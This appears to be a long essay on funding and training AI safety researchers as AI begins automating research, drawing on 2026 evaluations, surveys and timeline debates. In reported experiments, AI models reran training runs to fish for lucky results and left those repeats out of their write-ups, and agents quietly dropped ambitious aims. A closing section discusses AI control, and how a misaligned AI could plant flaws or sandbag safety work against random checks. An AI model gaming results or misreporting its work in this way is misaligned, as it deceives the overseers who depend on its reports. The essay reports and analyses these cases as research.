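The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at deciding whether a result meant anything. The model rarely repeated an experiment, while the strongest experts began by measuring how much the outcome varied between identical runs and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation.

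An employer who wants to improve a known score now has little reason to hire someone for their skill in choosing experiments. This weakens the case for hiring even the iterators with extreme taste that companies told MATS they wanted. People still had to choose the problem, decide how to measure success and question results that might have been luck.

### Choosing questions

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested whether models could find worthwhile questions themselves. Six models read seven recent papers on language models, then proposed and ranked five small experiments for each paper. A separate AI tried to run every experiment. AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 proposals to be sound, valuable and new.

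The models were not as good at choosing among their own ideas. Their top choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment they had written down first. The auditors were also AI models, so human researchers might have valued the proposals differently.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar gap in political science when they compared models with the published work of Jim Snyder, a leading scholar in the field. The newest models designed better studies than Snyder's but mostly failed to choose better questions. 杨 (2026), in *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of the comparisons on design, while Fable 5.1 was the only model that clearly beat Snyder on questions. Most doctoral students would also fail to choose better questions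 than a leading scholar. Since one model has already done so, choosing questions is a doubtful skill to plan a long career around.

Good taste in safety research is also hard to identify. Anthropic's AI Safety Taste Evaluation consists of 92 pairs of research proposals, with experienced safety researchers' judgments of which proposal in each pair is better. The raters initially agreed with other researchers only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the raters discussed their scores and Anthropic kept only the confident ones. Anthropic separately estimates that human researchers agree with the finished benchmark's preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, at its highest effort, matched those preferences 60% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing when there are only 92 pairs.

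If experienced researchers disagree this much, an employer who hires for research taste may partly be hiring people who share the employer's preferences. This would add to the advantage candidates already get from knowing the right people.

### Inventing a method and completing a project

AI has done worse when it had to invent something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to devise a new way of training a model after its initial training. The goal was to match the improvement from a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or could use the internet. Each had 3,000 chip-hours, 75 times the limit in TasteVal.

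Sol's best method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and seems to be copied from older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and picked the luckiest results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up entirely. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, showed signs of having memorised the human paper and also fell short of its result.

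Epoch set a demanding target, because the human method had already succeeded and many experts with the same budget would probably have failed to match it. The misleading write-ups matter more for hiring, because someone has to check such work closely, and the senior researchers best able to do that are already too busy to supervise juniors. A mathematician who left a department because the work had become checking AI's proofs may find that an AI safety employer also wants someone to check AI's work.

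Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the most open-ended of these tests in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, giving AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credits for computing. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

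The agents completed all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those of the human authors, but abandoned them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, yet finished with time to spare and more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults the human authors later found and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded to the reviews by adding caveats.

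The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a small sample. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures recurred, but stronger models have come out since. Two members of the team acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI. They recruited colleagues with other views, and the team still disagrees about whether the agents lacked creativity or became stuck on their early conclusions.

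Because of these failures, the ability to lead a project remains scarce. A project leader has to know when evidence is good enough, when to start again and how to spend the time available. Employers still seem to leave such decisions to people. Kanke cites a METR assessment of AI agents inside four leading companies, which found no evidence that any company relied on the agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

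Kapoor and Narayanan point out that research can speed up only so much if one part stays slow. Suppose that coding and experiments take 80% of a project's time and judgment takes 20%, and that AI makes coding and experiments a hundred times faster. The project then takes 20.8% as long as before, and judgment takes up 96% of that time, so a person who is good only at coding and experiments has little left to contribute.

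### How juniors become seniors

Researchers usually develop judgment by doing junior work. They run someone else's experiments, see which predictions fail and learn which results a supervisor distrusts. If AI agents run the experiments, newcomers may lose this training, just as doctoral students in mathematics are losing the problems that supervisors used to give beginners.

An employer who stops taking juniors saves supervision time immediately but runs short of senior staff years later. Suppose that each senior researcher supervises two juniors at a time, that half of the juniors become senior after five years, and that 10% of senior researchers leave each year. New seniors then add 20% a year (2 × 0.5 / 5), so after departures the number of seniors grows by 10% a year. If employers take half as many juniors, growth eventually falls to zero, but there is little sign of this for five years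 because the larger groups already in training are still becoming senior. The shortage may not matter if AI can do senior researchers' work by then, and that possibility affects whether funders should keep training juniors at all.

No single employer has much reason to prevent the shortage, since the juniors it trains can leave for a company that pays more. Fellowships spread the cost of training, but the employers told MATS that three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well under close supervision. Some wanted longer assessments, while others suggested four-week trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many people. Trials that short would help employers find people who already have judgment but give newcomers little time to develop it.

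AI could also make the training faster. In TasteVal, the experts chose experiments while an agent did all the coding, and a newcomer could practise in the same way. The trainee would predict each result, see what happened and compare their choices with an expert's. Each attempt would probably cost a few hundred dollars and take some of the trainee's time. The trainee could go through many more cycles of prediction and correction than a junior researcher who has to write all the code. No one has tested whether people learn as much without writing the code themselves, and the junior engineers who accept bad AI output are a reason to doubt it.

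Employers outside AI safety expect a similar shift towards experience. Rost and Stephany (*Will AI Replace Juniors?*, 2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy in summer 2026. Among firms that needed entry-level staff, 31.3% expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring over the next two years, and 5.5% expected an increase. For experienced staff, 24.9% expected a reduction and 10.1% an increase. Most firms expected no effect on either group.

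Rost and Stephany predicted that firms would hire more people with experience to oversee AI. Managers at the German firms instead expected to hire fewer people, both experienced and junior, with a larger drop for juniors. If AI safety employers do the same, the senior jobs they told MATS they wanted to fill may not increase in number as AI improves. The comparison is loose, because AI safety is growing quickly and many of the German firms aren't.

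The managers' answers were also forecasts, and business conditions seem to have influenced them. Among firms whose revenue was falling and likely to fall further, 41.9% expected AI to reduce entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms with mixed or steady revenue. Some managers may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

Rost and Stephany also ran an experiment in the survey. They asked managers to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity in entry-level work, and randomly described the work either as standardised or as requiring judgment and knowledge of the context. Managers who read the second description were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring someone. A junior who can do this more complex work has a better chance of getting hired, but has to learn it without the simpler tasks that used to come first.

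### The case for generalists

If AI takes over more of the research, the field could recruit more people for its other work. In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation, which run programmes for people entering AI safety, argued that one of the field's largest gaps was in competent generalists, by which they meant programme managers, recruiters, grantmakers, operations staff, communicators and founders. MATS would call many of these people amplifiers.

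They estimated that about seven programmes for such work would train around 300 people in 2026, a small fraction of the number finishing research fellowships. They also reported that a research vacancy attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract hundreds of applicants, of whom no more than five meet the core requirements.

Part of this shortage may come from requiring candidates to know a lot about AI safety. In a separate, small set of interviews, several leaders of AI safety organisations said that an experienced professional could learn enough about the field in weeks, but that professional judgment takes years to acquire. One organisation hired a senior person with no experience of AI safety, who soon made a large difference. The interviewees disagreed about whether this would work for research managers. One leader, who had filled a post through a referral,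 had no shortage.

Kairos and Constellation also estimated that the field had a few hundred people in non-research roles and a few thousand researchers. McAleese's 2025 count was much more even, with 600 technical staff and 500 non-technical staff, some of whom do policy research. The imbalance is therefore clearer among trainees than among people with jobs.

The argument most relevant to automation is that AI may take over safety research sooner than most other work. The alignment study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner provides some evidence for this. Anthropic reports that the automated researchers' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. But this was a well-defined training task, and AI does much worse on open-ended research, as the Epoch and Kirgis results show.

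AI can also do some generalist work. Epoch tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including two newer ones, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Neither result suggests that generalist work is much safer from automation than research.

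Policy jobs that depend on relationships may last longer. The governance employers MATS interviewed wanted people with direct experience of government, who knew how officials make decisions and could work with people they disagreed with. People learn much of this only by working in government, and legislators may well still prefer to deal with a person even if AI writes the briefing. Mathematicians who move into AI safety are unlikely to have that experience, though some could get it through a placement.

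The same MATS interviews also support the case for more researchers. Technical employers complained most about the lack of senior researchers, and most wanted to hire iterators. MATS suggested that training people who set research agendas might do more good than supplying more staff for existing ones. A programme manager can organise a fellowship but can't provide the technical supervision it needs. However, a manager who takes over ten hours of administration a week from each of four senior researchers frees 40 hours a week for research and mentoring. Hiring generalists may therefore be one of the quickest ways to give senior researchers more time for that work.

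Kairos and Constellation avoided claiming that generalists have more impact than researchers. They thought motivated juniors could learn generalist skills fairly quickly, which would make the training worthwhile even if powerful AI arrived within three years. That is harder to believe if employers mainly lack people with long professional experience, as the leaders in the smaller set of interviews suggested.

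To test the idea, they planned a three-month residency for 15 to 30 generalists, from June to August 2026, with projects such as organising conferences and building recruitment systems for small organisations. They hoped most residents who wanted a job would have one within a year, so the results won't be clear until the summer of 2027. Researchers may be difficult to recruit to such programmes because research offers recognisable steps and some standing among peers. Someone who leaves mathematics to run a recruitment system gives up that prestige, along with the problems they worked on.

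## Whether to train researchers now or pay for AI research later

Anyone who pays to train AI safety researchers is betting that the field will still need them when they finish. A funder who doubts this can save the money and pay for AI labour once AI is good enough to do the research. The choice depends on when a year's work does the most good, a question that people worried about existential risk were already discussing in 2014.

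### Ord's five considerations

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), described five effects that make work more valuable at some dates than at others. One of them, nearsightedness, favours waiting, because people see a threat less clearly the further away it is. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe may discover that another part of AI was the problem, that policy mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

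The other four effects favour starting early. Course setting means noticing that a movement is heading the wrong way and redirecting it, which saves more effort the sooner it happens. Self-improvement covers education, better management and anything else that makes a person or organisation more capable in the long term. Growth means using work now to get more work done later, for instance by recruiting people who recruit others. Serial depth matters when the stages of a job must be done in order.

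Ord thought an early hour of movement building could produce a hundred later hours. But growth levels off once the most easily interested people have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. He was least certain about serial depth, because the business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. He found it plausible that specific research done too early was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

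Training a researcher is a form of self-improvement and growth, so on this analysis it should come early. Nearsightedness about future threats still affects what to teach. Ord expected general resources such as money and influence to keep their value because people can redirect them when the threat changes. A fellow's skill at judging experiments is similarly adaptable, but skill with a tool for this year's models may not be.

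In 2014, experts surveyed about human-level AI gave a median date of 2040, so Ord recommended a decade of growth and course setting, with more of the specific research afterwards. That decade is over. If AI replaces the best human researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, it is time for the specific research, and new trainees may be too late. If it takes until the late 2030s, there is still plenty of time for growth.

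The essay first appeared at the Global Priorities Project. Twelve years later, a forum moderator revived it to ask whether people had spent the decade well. One commenter thought that the movement still had too little talent and power for the problems it faced, and that it had several times drawn people away from work that was helping it grow.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), argues that nobody should plan around a single date. He forecasts transformative AI, which could take over the world if misaligned and would double the rate of scientific progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. Experts disagree too much to justify a narrow range, and even those known for short timelines are very uncertain. In March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually every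 cognitive task, but he gave only a 27% chance of that happening by then.

Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. His other examples of slow projects include founding a research field, completing a PhD and training promising students in AI safety. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains their best option about half the time after accounting for how soon transformative AI might arrive.

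He agrees with preparing for early arrival more than its probability alone would justify, but worries that the AI safety community may have gone further and bet on it. In July he told Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that individuals should specialise in different timescales so that the community covers the whole range.

Ord said this before the autumn's results and the AI Futures Project's shorter forecasts. A shorter median forecast weakens his case but doesn't refute it as long as there is still a substantial chance of a long wait.

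Formal models of spending also depend on the long tail of AGI timelines. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models a philanthropist who decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research and how much to invest. In the model, if the research isn't sufficient when AGI arrives, everyone dies and the savings are useless. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concludes that funders should probably spend more now, but in all its results the heaviest spending starts after the most likely year for AGI.

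One reader found this so counterintuitive that they wondered whether it refuted the model. It may not, because Kokotajlo's March forecast also put nearly three-quarters of the probability after the most likely year.

### What a year of mentoring buys

Suppose a mentor gives up a year's research, worth 1 unit, to train two people. From the second year, each of them produces 0.5 units a year until AI automates their work at the end of year A. Together they produce A − 1 units, so the net gain is A − 2 units.

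Mentoring loses 0.5 units if automation comes after 18 months and gains 3 if it comes after five years. If both dates are equally likely, the average gain is 1.25. The average is positive because the mentor can lose at most the year given up, while the gain grows for as long as the trainees are useful. With a constant hazard rate, mentoring is worthwhile if the median wait is longer than a year. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is close to that threshold.

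The average counts a unit of research as equally valuable in both cases. If research did four times as much good in the short case, the average gain from mentoring would fall to 0.5 units, and at six times it would fall to zero. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, separates the probability of a scenario from its leverage, meaning how much good a given strategy would do if that scenario happened. It argues that leverage isn't obviously higher when timelines are short.

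The gain also shrinks if the trainees would have entered the field anyway, which is Thomas-Walters's concern about fellowships. It grows if AIs doing research need trained people to direct and check them. If each trainee makes possible 1 extra unit of reliable AI research during the year after automation, the net gain becomes A, and mentoring is worthwhile even if automation comes after 18 months.

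| Assumption | Automation after 1.5 years | After 5 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees are useful only until automation | −0.5 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Half of their work would have happened anyway | −0.75 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Each also adds 1 unit by directing and checking AI | 1.5 | 5 | 3.25 |
| They do so, but cost the mentor 2 units of supervision | −0.5 | 3 | 1.25 |

In the last row, the mentor could have directed 4 units of AI research during that year, but spends a quarter of that time on each trainee. The research lost to supervision equals what the trainees add. If automation comes soon, training people therefore helps only if they can learn within months to check AI research fairly independently.

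Ord gave Wiblin one reason to expect such work to exist. Even a superintelligent system might start out like a brilliant graduate, without the experience that senior jobs require. He thought catching up might take six months to 20 years, depending on the job. But he pointed out that a researcher who hands a four-hour task to AI misses the understanding that comes from doing the task. Trainees who rely heavily on AI may be poor at checking its work.

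### Keep training juniors, or recruit senior people

*We need unhobbled donors*, whose author works on AI safety communications, policy and field-building, argues that donors should give most of their money early. Strong programmes can recruit young people who are still deciding between safety and capability work, but newcomers need time to learn the field before they can do useful research. Large funders who arrive in 2028 will be able to expand existing organisations, but their money won't give people who started late the two years of experience they missed.

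The time training takes also counts against continuing it. The writer expects that it will get harder to train new people in time, until no fellowship is short enough. The mentor example also assumes that both trainees find work, but fellowships probably produce more people each year than the field has new jobs for. A funder who believes in training may therefore do more good by paying for jobs than for another cohort.

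Africa comes closest to arguing for experienced people only. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months, and concluded that the field should stop funding people mainly to do that work. Africa recommended that grantmakers instead fund open-ended technical work, efforts to turn vague worries into precise questions, and researchers with good taste.

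Suppose that a mentor spends three months bringing in one experienced researcher, who then produces 1 unit a year. The net gain is A − 0.5, which is more than the gain from training two juniors at any date. But the employers MATS interviewed already wanted such researchers and couldn't find enough of them. Funders who recruit only senior researchers will mostly move them between organisations, unless they recruit from outside the field, as MAISI does with professors.

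In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than experts did, which also weakens Africa's premise that judgment would stay scarce for 18 months. Africa guessed that well-defined mathematical work might take 6 to 12 months longer to automate than machine-learning experiments, but the mathematical results of May to November make this a poor reason for a funder to prefer mathematicians.

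### Saving money for AI labour

William MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue for waiting in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* They expect investments in AI to return perhaps 10 to 100 times the original sum. They would spend most of the money during the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI. By then a charity could expand without hiring, because AI could do the work of staff. The charity could use AI to research biodefence, computer security or interpretability, which markets might neglect.

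The plan works only if the investments do unusually well, AI is a real substitute for researchers, and donors can buy it when it matters. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* mainly disputes the benefit of high returns. In a draft, MacAskill had suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, which runs a platform for charitable grants, thinks the figure should be 30–50%.

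Manifund argues that other donors hold the same investments. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion now and provide half of the year's funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, the fortunes of people who own shares in AI companies will have grown tenfold too, and $10 billion might be 1% of a trillion-dollar total. If a donor's effect is proportional to their share of funding, waiting makes it 50 times smaller, assuming a year of philanthropy matters equally at both dates. Waiting would still be better if a year during the intelligence explosion mattered more than 50 times as much. MacAskill apparently thinks that period will be extremely important, but nobody has a good way to measure how important.

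The disagreement is narrower for training. MacAskill thinks the best spending now is often the kind that lets donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. Teaching people to direct AI researchers would probably qualify. Manifund adds that organisations need years to find out what works and earn trust, and that funders learn from their early grants. MacAskill similarly worries that good philanthropy may depend on a sequence of real-world lessons that AI can't speed up, an example of what Ord calls serial depth. If so, even a donor who saves most of the money would have reason to start some programmes now.

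Readers of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* also disagreed about the goal. Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted there, thought later money would matter much less because people would either have lost already or be winning with plenty of funding. A commenter answered that MacAskill expects futures in which humanity survives to differ enormously in quality, so he cares relatively more about steering towards the best ones. A donor whose main aim is to prevent extinction has less reason to wait. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* favours spending at once because new money will soon fill the good opportunities, although its writer used to suggest saving.

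Even a rich donor may be unable to buy the best AI. Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies would probably still be selling capable models when AI began to automate AI research, because competition was close. Later, one company might pull ahead and keep its best systems to itself, or charge a very high price because it could use the same chips to train something better. Cotra suggests that donors own chips or shares in companies such as Nvidia, so that their wealth rises with the price of computing. This protects a donor's ability to buy AI labour, but a tenfold return buys no more of it if the price also rises tenfold.

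Companies may also restrict access for safety reasons. In November 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

### Buying AI labour now

A funder who believes in automated research can start paying for it before the intelligence explosion. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, by someone at Apollo Research writing in a personal capacity, proposes that funders promise at least $100 million to teams that find ways to use that much computing to improve AI safety. Possible projects include monitoring AI agents and searching automatically for situations where models behave badly. An explicit promise might attract entrepreneurs who would otherwise start ordinary companies.

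Such a programme needs a measure of success. The proposal suggests counting the distinct, seriously misaligned features that AI finds inside a model and that a human expert would judge genuine and varied. One reader feared that teams would improve the number without making AI safer. The writer accepted this risk and thought funders would learn to stop a programme if its measure always failed in this way. Another reader pointed out that grantmakers' time was also limited, so a programme like this might distract them from ordinary grants.

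Human experts may be a bigger constraint than money. An average attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 in TasteVal cost $282, so $100 million would pay for about 355,000 similar attempts. If checking each one took a person an hour, it would occupy about 200 people for a year, equal to a third of the technical staff in McAleese's 2025 count. Unless AI also does the checking, spending on AI labour increases the demand for trained researchers.

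### Research that gives later AI a direction

Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* for working now on theories that humans won't have time to finish. People will have to tell capable AI researchers what to work on. They could ask them to continue a half-developed theory of agent foundations, but without one they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment. On this view, a mathematician's incomplete work could be useful even if automation comes in 2027.

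The argument holds only if someone puts AI to work on the theory. One reader thought company leaders would decide whether to do so, and that theorists should therefore focus on making their research credible to those leaders. Another replied that outside researchers could use publicly available models, as they do today. That would help less if companies kept their best models or most of their computing power for themselves.

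Another objection is that, if only months remain, deep theory takes time away from monitoring existing systems or working on policy. One critic estimated that short timelines cut the value of long-term research by about a factor of ten. The theory could also be wrong and mislead the AI that inherits it. Nesov's argument shows that unfinished theory can have some value, but a funder still has to compare it with work that will be useful before automation.

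Training should probably teach researchers to write down which questions matter, which approaches have failed and how to recognise a good answer, since a later AI can use all of that. A new theorem that nobody connects to a safety problem would be much less helpful.

### Paying for what AI will do last

Cotra advises people to think about what AI will be worst at when it first becomes very useful, and to do those things now. Projects such as stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines or getting governments used to the idea of a treaty take a long time, however good the ideas are. Kairos and Constellation make a related case for funding generalists.

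But people have often been wrong about what AI will do last, and the last task to be automated isn't always the most valuable. Cotra also gives funders almost the opposite advice, which is to find out what AI does well and fund that, because each dollar will buy more. If AI became very good at mathematics, for example, a funder might move its technical grants towards mathematical safety research. AI did become very good at mathematics in 2026, which strengthens the case for programmes like MAISI, provided the mathematicians learn to direct AI rather than compete with it.

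A funder can follow both pieces of advice by paying for AI to do the work it does well and for people to do the rest. In mathematical safety research, people would choose definitions and judge whether a theorem has useful implications for a real system. This work suits senior mathematicians who have studied AI safety, but is difficult as a first job for anyone else.

### Whether to trust AI with alignment research

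Plans to replace human researchers assume that people can trust AI to help make AI safe. Cotra says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect AI to do a growing share of their safety work. For this to succeed, AI has to spend something like six months or a year capable enough to transform safety research but not yet uncontrollable. If AI became superintelligent within days or weeks, people might not notice in time. AI might also become excellent at making AI more powerful while remaining poor at safety research.

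The plan could partly work. Much safety research closely resembles ordinary machine learning, and the researchers who do it already get large speed-ups from AI. Cotra is fairly optimistic that control techniques can get useful work out of early systems even if those systems are untrustworthy. Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of safely automating alignment research, starting with work that people can check by experiment or formal proof.

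One of Nesov's critics objected that the AI doing the research would itself be misaligned. Such a system might help with capability work but hold back on safety. Cotra considers this possible but expects a more ordinary failure, where competitive pressure keeps companies from ever redirecting enough AI labour to safety. A company whose AI could do the work of 100,000 very able people might assign the equivalent of only 100 to safety. A law could require half of a company's computing to go to safety, but enforcing it would take inspectors who could tell what counts as safety research, and Cotra doubts that governments have enough of them.

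Someone also has to judge the results. Africa reports a view from Google DeepMind that evaluating alignment may be fundamentally harder than achieving it. Random checks work much better against carelessness than against sabotage. Suppose AI produces 1,000 research results and people have time to check 100 of them, chosen at random. If one in ten contains an honest mistake, the checkers will find about ten and know that something is wrong. But if the AI has planted a single dangerous flaw, they have a 90% chance of missing it.

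AI can check the other 900, but a model trained in the same way may have the same faults. A computer-checked proof is more reliable, as it would be for the Riemann hypothesis, because the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. But it can still prove the wrong thing if safety is poorly defined. Epoch AI also found misleading write-ups, which are another reason for caution.

For now, the evidence supports using AI for safety research that people can test, and keeping enough trained people to test it. It doesn't support a foundation saving its money, letting the supply of human researchers shrink, and later giving AI both the research and the checking. Manifund made a cruder version of this point about giving AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment, asking, "we're just letting AI take over?"

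### What funders have chosen so far

Funders have mostly paid for people. Cotra said that more than 80% of Coefficient Giving's grant money went to salaries, although the foundation also bought ChatGPT subscriptions and computing credits for many grantees. She wanted the foundation to track the share going to AI labour and ask whether that share was rising in line with AI's abilities. Nobody seems to have published such a breakdown for the field as a whole in 2025 or 2026.

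Training programmes already combine training people with paying for AI research. MATS offered its autumn 2026 fellows more for computing than for their living stipend. Africa reported in March that one group was spending millions more on computing for safety research, and that the research organisations LASR and FAR had early plans to automate some of their projects.

At MATS's autumn rates, the stipend and computing budget for a ten-week fellowship come to about $30,000, excluding housing, meals, travel and staff. The same $100 million that would buy 355,000 AI attempts could therefore cover these costs for about 3,300 fellows, more than Żurek expects all research fellowships to produce in 2026. But it wouldn't produce mentors for them, and the shortage of senior people soon limits what a funder can achieve by paying for either fellowships or AI research.

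Coefficient Giving's grant to MAISI may ease that shortage, because it brings in professors who already know how to supervise research. Other programmes, such as Anthropic's safety fellowship and the generalist residency run by Kairos and Constellation, tend to take newcomers.

Some donors are slow to spend their money. According to *We need unhobbled donors*, the Future of Life Institute reportedly held several hundred million dollars and paid out only about $30 million in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion without saying over what period. Good projects often wait three to six months for a funding decision. Slow giving has much the same effect as MacAskill's plan would, but it probably results more from caution and a lack of staff than from a decision to save for AI labour.

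Cotra said a proposal at Coefficient Giving usually starts with a junior employee and passes through two to four layers of approval. That would be too slow for a sudden billion-dollar purchase of AI research. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and its foundation's grants fell through, Cotra moved faster, making about 50 grants in roughly six weeks, but couldn't look into any of them deeply. A funder planning to spend heavily during an intelligence explosion would face the same problem with much larger sums, so it would need to train grantmakers and practice making quick decisions beforehand.

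### If AI development slows

Amodei's November essay also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In the mentor example, each 90-day wait adds about 0.25 units to the gain from training two people. If automation would otherwise come after 18 months, mentoring would roughly break even with two such waits. This assumes each wait delays automation by the full 90 days, but the delay may be shorter because companies could continue other research with their existing models and competitors might not wait at all.

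A slowdown during automation would matter more. Cotra would like the transition from automated AI research to vastly superhuman AI to take ten or twenty years instead of one. If each trainee added 1 unit a year for ten years by directing and checking AI, the net gain from mentoring would rise from A to A + 18. People trained now would have time to become senior, and those who started in 2028 would also have time to be useful. Postponing the mentoring by a year would still lose 1 unit, unless the mentor used that year to learn what the trainees would need to know.

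Slower progress would also give savers longer to use AI for safety research, but it would probably reduce the investment returns that MacAskill and Davidson are counting on. Their case for waiting would then depend more on AI labour being better than human labour, and less on having ten or a hundred times as much money.

Ord prefers a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause, because a pause implies that development will resume automatically, whereas under a moratorium society would first need a compelling reason to resume. He acknowledges that computing power might build up in the meantime, leaving many companies or countries just below the limit and ready to race once it was lifted. Cotra would rather development continue slowly than stop and then jump ahead. After a jump, a funder who had put off training researchers because there seemed to be plenty of time might have only months to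 find people who could check what AI was doing.
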